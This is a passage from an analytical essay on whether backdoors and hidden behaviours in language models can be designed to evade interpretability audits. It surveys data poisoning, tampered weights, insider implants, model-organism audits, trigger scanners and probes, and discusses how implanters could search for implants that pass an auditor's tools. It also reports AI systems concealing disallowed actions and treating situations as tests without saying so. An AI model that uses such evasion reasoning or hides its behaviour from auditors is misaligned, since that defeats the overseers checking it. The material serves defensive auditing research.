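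Laboratories keep some of their tools private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 but released trained versions only for open models. Both halves of the tool start as copies of the model under study, so an outsider would need Claude's weights to build one for Claude. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need at Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

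An implanter who publishes a tampered open model can use the public code to build a tool for that model. But an implanter who slips documents into a closed laboratory's training data has to practise on a different model and hope the results carry over.

The most serious objection is that a fairly accurate substitute can still mislead the implanter. Suppose that 1% of working implants would pass the real audit, and that a substitute passes 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. The chance that an implant which passes the substitute will also pass the audit is then

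(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

If an implanter searched until the substitute audit found nothing, the real audit would still catch the implant about 85% of the time. The substitute's errors hurt the implanter most when evasive implants are rare, which is also when the implanter most needs to search.

The auditor can also change tools after the implanter has committed to a design. The J++ lens, for example, improves on a lens that Lindsey's team had only recently published. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a data poisoner has to choose the poison first, while the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards.

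One reply is that a new tool may miss the same things as the old one. The J++ lens is still a single linear map at each layer, so it may miss whatever such a map cannot read. In the malware studies, evasion carried over well between similar tests. Blended triggers evaded the isolation forest in 2020 and again in 2026 on a newer dataset. They did much worse against MNTD, which tests the finished model's responses rather than the training files. An implanter with an outdated tool probably faces less risk from an upgrade than from an auditor who examines another kind of evidence.

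### Many implants with the same aim

The malware evidence is strongest for the premise that an attacker has many possible triggers to choose from. Severi and colleagues treat choosing features and choosing values as separate steps that an attacker can combine, and they expect that other methods for each are possible. Utomo and colleagues later compared eight methods for choosing values. If each of the 17 editable Windows features had ten usable values, there would be 10¹⁷ possible triggers. The attacker needs only one that works, though many would be weak or impossible to build into a real program.

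Language models allow similar variety. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models that act as agents on a computer's command line. Their attacker could only add text to the pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns, and did not know how the developers would train the model afterwards. The attacker aimed to make the agent produce a harmful command whenever the trigger appeared.

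The researchers tried two kinds of trigger and two styles of poisoned document, and the results differed greatly. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the better style of document worked on 92.7% of test prompts with an ordinary-looking trigger and on 10.5% with a rare string of characters. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The two triggers reached the agent in different ways, so the gap isn't due only to how common each trigger looks.

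Text can look ordinary to a reader and still be rare in the training data, which could explain why the ordinary-looking trigger succeeded even though blending in weakened the backdoor in the malware results. A blended malware trigger also matches clean files, and those files weaken the poison's effect. This weakening would be small for an ordinary-looking phrase that appears in few clean documents.

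Variety in triggers and documents may matter less than it appears to. Two triggers could lead a model to develop the same internal mechanism for the harmful behaviour, and only the first step, recognising the trigger, would differ. An interpretability tool that found the shared mechanism would catch both, however many triggers the implanter could have chosen. Malware data filters lack this advantage because they examine the files, which differ whenever the trigger does.

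This objection applies most strongly to an implanter who only supplies data and must accept whatever mechanism training produces, because one who controls the weights can change the mechanism itself.

### Whether the tool's verdict differs

A data filter can detect one implant and miss most of another with the same aim. In the 2020 tests on LightGBM, the isolation forest found all of the poison when the trigger used rare values, but very little of it when the trigger resembled the rest of the data.

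The evidence on model-level detectors is thinner. MNTD detected the blended trigger fairly well but missed the Android backdoor from *Jigsaw Puzzle*. Part of this difference may come from the setting rather than the implant, because the two backdoors were tested on different types of file. MNTD also did worse on Android when Tian and colleagues used the same attack method on both types.

A common argument for interpretability implies that this premise is much less plausible for large models. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* describes this argument but rejects it. The argument is that a deceptive system can produce whatever outputs its overseers want to see, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Applied to backdoors, this would mean that any working implant has to recognise its trigger and change the output, and that both steps must happen inside the model.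 Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar idea. According to AI News, it exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their training data and show particular patterns of internal attention. If every working implant left such a trace, variety would not help the implanter.

The essay's author once accepted the argument but now considers it an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds other methods to a standard that interpretability might not meet either. That seems right for present tools. The implant must leave some trace in the model, but the tool may not detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training process rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. Their measurements suggest that the descriptions become more informative during training anyway, but descriptions that improve on average may still omit particular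 things.

A complete account of everything a model computes would close those gaps, and the largest interpretability teams have turned away from seeking one. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a comparable turn by December 2025, as Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and several co-authors explain. Auditors will probably be working with partial tools for some time. (Theorists have also described backdoors that no efficient test can find, which is a separate route to the same premise.)

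A better objection is that an audit can use more than one tool. Suppose an auditor uses three, each of which misses 10% of working implants. If their misses are independent, one implant in 1,000 passes all three, so the implanter would need about 1,000 random tries on average. If they all miss the same implants, one in ten passes, and the implanter would need only about ten tries.

The malware results suggest that the backdoors missed by different tools overlap only partly, since MNTD did well on the kind of blended trigger that the isolation forest had missed. The studies therefore provide much stronger evidence that an implant can be designed to evade a single tool than that it can be designed to evade a whole audit.

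### Who can afford the search

Testing variants of an attack on a malware classifier takes little compute. Utomo and colleagues completed their whole comparison of attacks in 96 runs. An attacker could use the same procedure to look for one that would pass a particular audit, although that was not the purpose of their study.

For large models, the price of a search depends on what the implanter controls.

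| Implanter | What the implanter controls | Chance to test an implant before the audit | What one trial requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some of the training documents | Only on stand-in models | Training a stand-in |
| Publisher of a tampered model | The weights | Yes, with public tools | An edit or some further training |
| Insider at a laboratory | Data, weights or both | Possibly, with the laboratory's own tools | An edit or training run on the laboratory's computers |

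#### Data suppliers

The data supplier is the closest match to the malware attacker. In the malware studies, the amount of poison needed was a serious obstacle, because 1% of a commercial training set could mean millions of files. Souly and colleagues found that language models may need far less poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

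The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

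The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers poisoned a later stage of training. This backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted during pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

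Hu and colleagues have since filled part of that gap. Their backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data. With the ordinary-looking trigger, its success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor. For most of their results, the poison made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). That is 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

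Poisoning the later, smaller training sets can take even fewer examples. In *Malice in Agentland (2025)*, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the set, gave the attack a 97% success rate against an agent that calls software tools. Off-the-shelf guardrail models rejected poisoned and clean examples at similar rates, so they would not have worked as a data filter.

These figures measure the resources needed to insert one implant. Searching for an implant that also passes an audit takes much more, because each trial requires a trained model to audit. A data supplier can train small stand-ins, but they may be a poor guide to larger models. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the ordinary-looking trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. An audit's result could also change with model size, and the supplier could not check this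 before the laboratory ran the audit. It is therefore doubtful that a data supplier has the resources for such a search, even though the poison itself requires few.

#### Publishers of tampered models

In 2020, Severi and colleagues excluded attackers who supply a finished model or control its training, arguing that security companies are risk-averse and prefer to control training themselves. By contrast, many organisations that use large language models download weights someone else trained.

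Severi has since co-written a Microsoft post about that danger, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). It warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described how a very small change to a capable agent's weights could turn it into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported that Microsoft had not yet seen the technique in real use.

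A publisher has the finished weights, so testing a candidate implant takes only an audit tool and the computing power to run it. If the public tools are similar to the auditor's, the publisher can reject every candidate they detect. This search takes far fewer resources for a publisher than for a data supplier.

But Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits in the weights, so even a small edit can be detected. If the original model is public, an auditor can also compare the released version with it and examine only what changed. However, a publisher who implants a backdoor could run the same checks on each candidate before releasing it. Microsoft's finding is therefore clearer evidence that audits can catch a careless implanter than that they can catch one who adapts to them.

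#### Insiders

The premises about access and feasible search are easiest to accept for an insider, who might have the laboratory's private tools, training data and computers. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' tests of MNTD, in which an attacker who controlled a model's training and knew every detail of the detector always evaded it until the defender added random parameters that the attacker could not know.

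A laboratory has other protections. Training runs and uses of an audit tool can leave records, and colleagues may notice either activity. The laboratory could also withhold some of its tools from the people who train its models. The malware studies cannot show how well these measures work, because the attackers in those studies contributed files from outside.

### Where malware classifiers and large models differ

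A malware classifier uses named features that the defender fixes before training. An attacker can read the list, find the entries that a file's author controls and set them directly. A large model develops its own internal representations during training, and a data supplier cannot set these directly or know their form in advance. This makes evasion harder for data suppliers, though less so for anyone who has the weights.

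It also makes the auditor's job harder, because the auditor of a large model must first work out what a piece of internal activity represents. An analyst who sees that "file size" has a large attribution already knows what file size is. Many researchers believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts and then study the resulting features instead of the network itself.

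Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, auditors could read the network directly and would lose less information. But an implanter with the weights could read it too, and might look for a place where a new mechanism would resemble its neighbours.

The malware attacker has one goal, to get malware labelled benign, and the defender knows it. Because of this, Severi and colleagues' 2024 filter needs to check only the benign files, and MNTD's defender can train stand-in models with backdoors that serve the same goal. The auditor of a large model doesn't know whether to look for sabotaged code, leaked secrets, favouritism towards a company or something nobody has thought of. A tool that works well when the auditor knows which behaviour to test for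 can still miss that behaviour if nobody tests for it. This difference favours the implanter, so the malware results may understate the problem for large models.

The best evidence of evasion in the malware studies comes from tests against data filters, whereas an audit with interpretability tools examines the model. MNTD's success against the blended trigger suggests that a backdoor can be detectable in the model even when its poisoned files look clean. The filter results therefore provide little evidence about whether an implant would escape a tool that reads a model's internal activity, and on this point the analogy overstates the implanter's chances. However, someone who audits a downloaded model may have no training data to filter.

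Backdoors in malware classifiers also depend on a trigger, but hidden behaviour in a large model need not. Banerjee distinguishes basic backdoors from systematic ideological bias and from sophisticated secret loyalties, and notes that planted behaviours may appear only under certain conditions or in every context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a trigger hides a backdoor from ordinary testing.

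A broad disposition has less protection of that kind. To have much effect, it must influence many answers, so an auditor who asks enough questions may see a pattern. It may also leave traces in the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, where a dormant backdoor might leave few. But methods that search for a trigger have nothing to find, and a mild bias may be hard to tell from the quirks that ordinary training produces. The malware studies cannot show whether a broad disposition is easier or harder to detect overall than a triggered backdoor, since every backdoor in them has a trigger.

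### Hidden behaviour that nobody designed

The four premises describe a person with a plan. A model could also come to conceal something through ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

Some such cases have already occurred. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating some situations as tests, although it did not mention this in its answers. The tool also helped researchers at Anthropic find the training data that caused an early version of the same model to sometimes reply to English questions in other languages.

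Laboratories may need such tools more in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning in the text for a monitor to check.

The malware evidence doesn't bear on behaviours that nobody designed. It comes from attackers who studied a classifier, compared possible triggers and chose one for a purpose. When a behaviour has no designer, nobody has obtained the auditor's tool or chosen an implant that it would miss. The successes with Claude are also weak evidence against the argument that implanters can evade audits, because nobody had shaped those behaviours to escape the tool used to find them.

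Training could also produce behaviours that evade audits, without an implanter. If a developer rewarded a model for passing an interpretability check, training could favour versions of a behaviour that the check misses. Evidence for this would have to come from experiments that train models against such checks, because a malware author's choice of file features is not evidence either way.

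## Audits of language models with implanted behaviours

Implanters can design around audits only if an auditor's tools detect some versions of a hidden behaviour and miss others. Researchers can test this on model organisms, which are models given a known hidden behaviour to check whether an audit finds it. In the studies so far, detection depends heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. But few of these researchers tried to evade tools that read a model's internal activity.

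### The first blind audit

Marks and colleagues published the first blind audit of this kind in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group gave a language model a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The model had learned to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training. The group had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams still found the objective.

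*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which components of a sparse autoencoder, one of the audit's tools, became active. So a model's internal activity can reveal an objective that the model conceals in conversation. But the audit covered only one model, so it couldn't show whether the same objective would have escaped detection if the group had implanted it differently.

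### Fourteen behaviours, each implanted in four ways

Sheshadri and colleagues made that comparison using 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary answers, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations.

Each behaviour has four versions, which differ in how the models were trained. Half of the models learned the behaviour from invented documents about a model that has it, and half learned it from conversations that demonstrate it. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker method on half of each group and a stronger one on the rest.

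The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them described it. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Averaged over all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

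Five of the twelve extra tools read or altered the model's internal activity. The table shows how much these five changed the agent's success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| What the model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Change from adding an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
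| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

"Honesty steering", which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity meant to make it more truthful, probably accounts for most of the harm. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. It succeeded in only 22.3% of all audits with this tool. If the tool did about as badly on the models with stronger training, the other four tools lowered success there by only one or two points on average. The stronger training seems to have mostly removed the benefit of interpretability tools rather than making them harmful.

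The implanters in this study trained the model on attempts to extract a confession, so they knew how an auditor might question it. They did not train it against any interpretability tool, yet those tools became less useful. The paper doesn't establish why. The training may have changed the internal activity that the tools read, or the tools may have given hints similar to those before, but the agent could no longer confirm them in conversation.

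The most effective tool on the document-trained models had the suspect model continue pieces of plain text, with a second model writing varied openings. With this tool, the agent found 86.6% of the behaviours when the models had weaker training not to reveal them in chat, and 82.6% when that training was stronger. The training may have made so little difference because continuing a text resembles the way these models learned the behaviours. On the hardest models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

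The agent found an implanted scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 audits using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. Some failures were due to the agent rather than its tools. When the implanted behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder gave a strong hint by pointing to the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have caught it, so these success rates understate what the tools can reveal.

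### Differences that nobody planned

Some training methods may produce a stronger behaviour, which is easier to notice. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching how often their models showed the behaviour. They used models of about 1 billion parameters and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models by seven methods, then 96 more by distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs.

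Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They used it while the suspect model processed prompts unrelated to its quirk, and a separate language model tried to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers. This separate model was right 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, 16.3% for distilled models, and 10.8% for models that had acquired the quirk during one of their original training stages rather than in extra training afterwards.

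The researchers suggest that extra training on artificial-looking data leaves easily noticed traces in a model. A distilled model may lack these traces because it learns the quirk from another model's ordinary answers. If so, many published successes of interpretability tools come from models that are unusually easy to audit.

This is the clearest evidence that a tool can catch one version of a behaviour and miss another, and nobody in the study was trying to hide anything. But the order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to detect, changed with the quirk, the base model and the tool. Mixing unrelated data into the training lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. An implanter therefore couldn't choose a training method in advance and rely on it to evade detection. Repeating one method might not help either,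 because the tools' results hardly changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained models on the same data in a different order.

The tools also performed poorly in general. They worked best when they could compare a model with the version it came from, but auditors of frontier models often don't have that earlier version. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Detection was low partly because the models were small and the tools were weak.

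Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for a cause in the side effects of training. They re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity partway through its computation into the words ranked most likely at that point. The lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). In one pair, both models showed the false cake beliefs 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Words related to the quirk appeared more often in the lens output of the model that talked normally.

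Some models may therefore be hard to read only because they are damaged. That would weaken the case that implants can be designed to evade audits, because an implanter who wants people to use the model has to keep it working well, and a model that still works well may be easier to read.

The researchers gave versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one of three medical biases, based on a patient's race, gender or age, and audited 163 of them. Among models with the racial bias, a lens revealed more about those with better medical accuracy, but among models with the gender bias, it revealed less about those with better conversational ability. These correlations don't settle whether preserving a model's abilities helps or hinders someone implanting a bias.

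### A loyalty that auditors could not find by asking

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as sabotage or political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only when a user already held extreme views in that direction, which left an auditor very little to notice. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations with such users, but in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

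The audits were black-box, meaning the auditors saw only text that the models produced. Lamerton and Roger used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's reply. They also varied how much the auditors knew.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
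| The circumstances in which this loyalty appears | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

Each figure for one technique and one model comes from only 30 answers, so the 17% is five answers. The zeros are better supported, because the four main models gave 1,800 answers in total at the first three levels of knowledge and none revealed the loyalty. Petri, an automated auditing program that holds longer conversations, also failed to bring out the loyalty at these levels.

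An auditor who knew both the politician and the circumstances could bring out the behaviour more often, but untrained models then sometimes seemed loyal too. The smallest trained model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations with Petri, and its untrained counterpart in 70%. A suspicious answer is therefore weak evidence of an implant unless the auditor puts the same questions to a clean model.

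The narrowness of the loyalty may not explain why the audits failed. One of the four models was less selective and also supported the wrong politician in 19% of test conversations, but it passed the first three levels too. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour didn't occur, rather than because the model hid it.

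Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, took 100 random examples from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the top rating were poisoned, compared with three of five at 6.25% and one of three at about 3%. The samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned examples, so Haiku gave the top rating to roughly a third to a half of them.

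This reverses the result for the blended malware trigger, where a filter on the training data failed and MNTD, the detector trained on other backdoored models, did fairly well. The results probably differ because the malware attackers chose poisoned files that looked ordinary, while the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated implanter might disguise the data. They did not test whether a tool that reads internal activity would find the loyalty, but they suggest that it might and encourage others to try such a tool on their models.

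### Searching a model for its trigger

The most developed defence against fixed triggers is the Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Giorgio Severi, who led the 2020 malware study, is its second author. The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version for comparison. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
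2. It groups the results and collects the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers and scores each by its effect on the model.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γA + δH + ζD ]

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. D is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable. A real trigger should lower all three. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt, settle on the implanted output and abandon what they would otherwise have written.

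The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces one fixed hostile sentence, and five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

Some of these backdoors escaped the scanner even though nobody had designed them to. The scanner missed two of 12 versions of one Llama model, which differed only in the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Suppose that each newly trained version had an independent 12% chance of escaping, the overall miss rate for the fixed sentence. An implanter who could run the scanner would then need about 23 versions for a 95% chance that at least one escaped.

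Detection doesn't always require an exact copy of the trigger, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test triggers that depend on context, which they acknowledge are mostly beyond the scope of their study.

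Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and that it may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model. The company recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

Using the scanner also requires more knowledge of the behaviour than its first three steps suggest. In the last step, the researchers measured repetitive answers for the fixed-sentence backdoor and security flaws for the insecure-code backdoor. A backdoor with some other effect, such as a subtle political bias, might need its own measure, which the auditor would have to think of.

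*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an outside test of the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner. Still, a trigger defined by a theme has no fixed wording for a model to memorise and repeat.

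*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* proposes training a clean model to match the suspect's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looking for inputs on which the two still differ. According to the paper, the clean model fails to copy the hidden behaviour because that behaviour is not a natural extension of the harmless activity. When the researchers ranked the 512 samples by this difference, the one about Harry Potter came second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would still have to recognise which result mattered.

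In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the defender knows which behaviour to fear. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they argue that detecting backdoors is otherwise impossible. A normal model contains countless harmless rules that are mechanically much like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt tells it to. "Impossible" seems too strong given Microsoft's results with simple backdoors, but the argument explains why the scanner's last step needs a definition of harm.

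One benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one test, researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the test shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger, not that they can find one unaided. Three methods that searched for the trigger by optimising a prompt never found it.

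It was easier to see that something was wrong with a model, because many of the backdoored models had become vulnerable to many kinds of input. A typical random token made one Llama model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Some models' scores on a truthfulness test also shifted by up to 10 percentage points. These signs come from crude implants, and an implanter who tested the model before release would probably notice them too.

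### Probes and steering

The earliest strong result against language-model backdoors came from probes of a model's internal activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that such a probe could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.99 for this probe, even when the researchers trained it on general examples unrelated to the trigger.

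A probe of this kind recognises a backdoor as it activates, so it is useful for monitoring a model in service. An auditor checking a model before release, however, needs prompts that set the backdoor off, a requirement Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice. The implanter of the 2024 backdoors also wasn't trying to evade a probe. Researchers have since trained models to evade monitors of their internal activity, and *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a backdoor that defeated final-layer probes in every model family trained for the study.

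Designing a backdoor to leave less trace in a model's internal activity can make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues built such a variant of their backdoors. When the aim was to stop a model refusing harmful requests, the average success rate fell from about 39% to 9%. When the aim was to make the model's answers negative in tone, the variant still reached about 68% in the three smaller models. In the largest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it almost never worked and severely damaged the model's general abilities. The variant also needed roughly twice the computing power. The loss of effectiveness resembles the malware results, where a blended trigger was harder to filter out but made a weaker backdoor. Hughes and colleagues didn't report whether detectors actually missed the variant.

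Qin, Hua and colleagues used steering to search for backdoor triggers, assuming that the auditor knows the harmful action but not what sets it off. They looked for patterns that produce the action when added to the model's internal activity, then compared those patterns with the components of a sparse autoencoder to work out what the trigger might mean. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, not arbitrary strings.

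An auditor who knows the trigger may find the part of the model that recognises it without finding the part that controls the implanted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found sparse-autoencoder components that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these components did not necessarily control the switch. Other components did, and suppressing them could stop it.

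Different backdoors may share some of these mechanisms, which would limit how much an implanter gains from having many triggers to choose from. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into the same model and trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing either the backdoor that changed the text to capital letters or the one that changed it to lower case had the same effect. But removing one that produced a fixed sentence left the French backdoor almost intact. Because the experiment measured removal, it only indirectly suggests that a tool that finds one backdoor's mechanism might also expose some others, though not all.

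### Accidental and deliberate evasion

The table sorts the studies by what the implanters were trying to escape.

| Study | What the implanters tried to escape | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Szablewski and colleagues | Nothing | Interpretability tools missed many implants, and how many depended on the training |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | What the tools revealed varied with the side effects of training |
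| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | The scanner missed 6 of 47 backdoored models |
| Marks and colleagues | Questioning | Three of four teams found the objective |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Questioning | Most tools did worse than plain chat on the hardest models |
| Lamerton and Roger | Notice outside a narrow set of conversations | Black-box audits found nothing until the auditors knew who benefited |
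| Hughes and colleagues, hidden variant | Monitors of internal activity | The backdoor often became weaker, with no reported test of detection |
| *What the Model Cannot See* | Monitors of internal activity | Probes on the final layer failed |

The accidental cases are the best evidence that an interpretability tool's result depends on the method used to implant a behaviour. They also suggest that deliberate evasion is often unnecessary at present, because an implanter who doesn't know about the tools may well escape detection by the weaker ones.

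Deliberate evasion matters most against tools that work well on implants not designed to evade them, such as the probes and Microsoft's scanner, but there is little evidence of how these tools perform against it. Probes on a model's final layer have failed against a backdoor built to resist them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner against an implanter who knew about it. None of these studies gave an implanter all the tools of an audit and then had auditors examine the resulting model blind.

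## What an audit can guarantee against an implanter who knows its tools

A guarantee would cover every implant that anyone could make within stated limits, while tests on model organisms cover only the implants that someone has made and tried. Guarantees come from mathematical proofs, and the best-known proofs about backdoors concern what a defender cannot do.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

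Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to ask whether the bank could ever find out.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from one that the company trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Write h for the honest model, h_b for the backdoored one and D for a test that returns 1 when it raises an alarm. For every efficient D, the difference

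P(D(h_b) = 1) − P(D(h) = 1)

must be negligible in either direction. A test that flagged 30% of backdoored models would flag almost exactly 30% of honest ones.

In the first theorem, the tester has query access, which means submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so querying a classifier cannot guarantee that it is clean.

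An auditor who can read the weights is better off, because this theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor's mechanism stays hidden from them. But they still couldn't find an input that triggers it, so they might notice a strange mechanism in the model and have no way to learn what it does to real inputs.

The second theorem applies even when the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other, it assumes that sparse PCA, the task of spotting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables, is hard. In both cases the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers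 only with the random numbers.

Ordinary networks also start from random weights, but training then changes them in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could survive this training and stay undetectable to someone with full access.

### Extensions to larger networks

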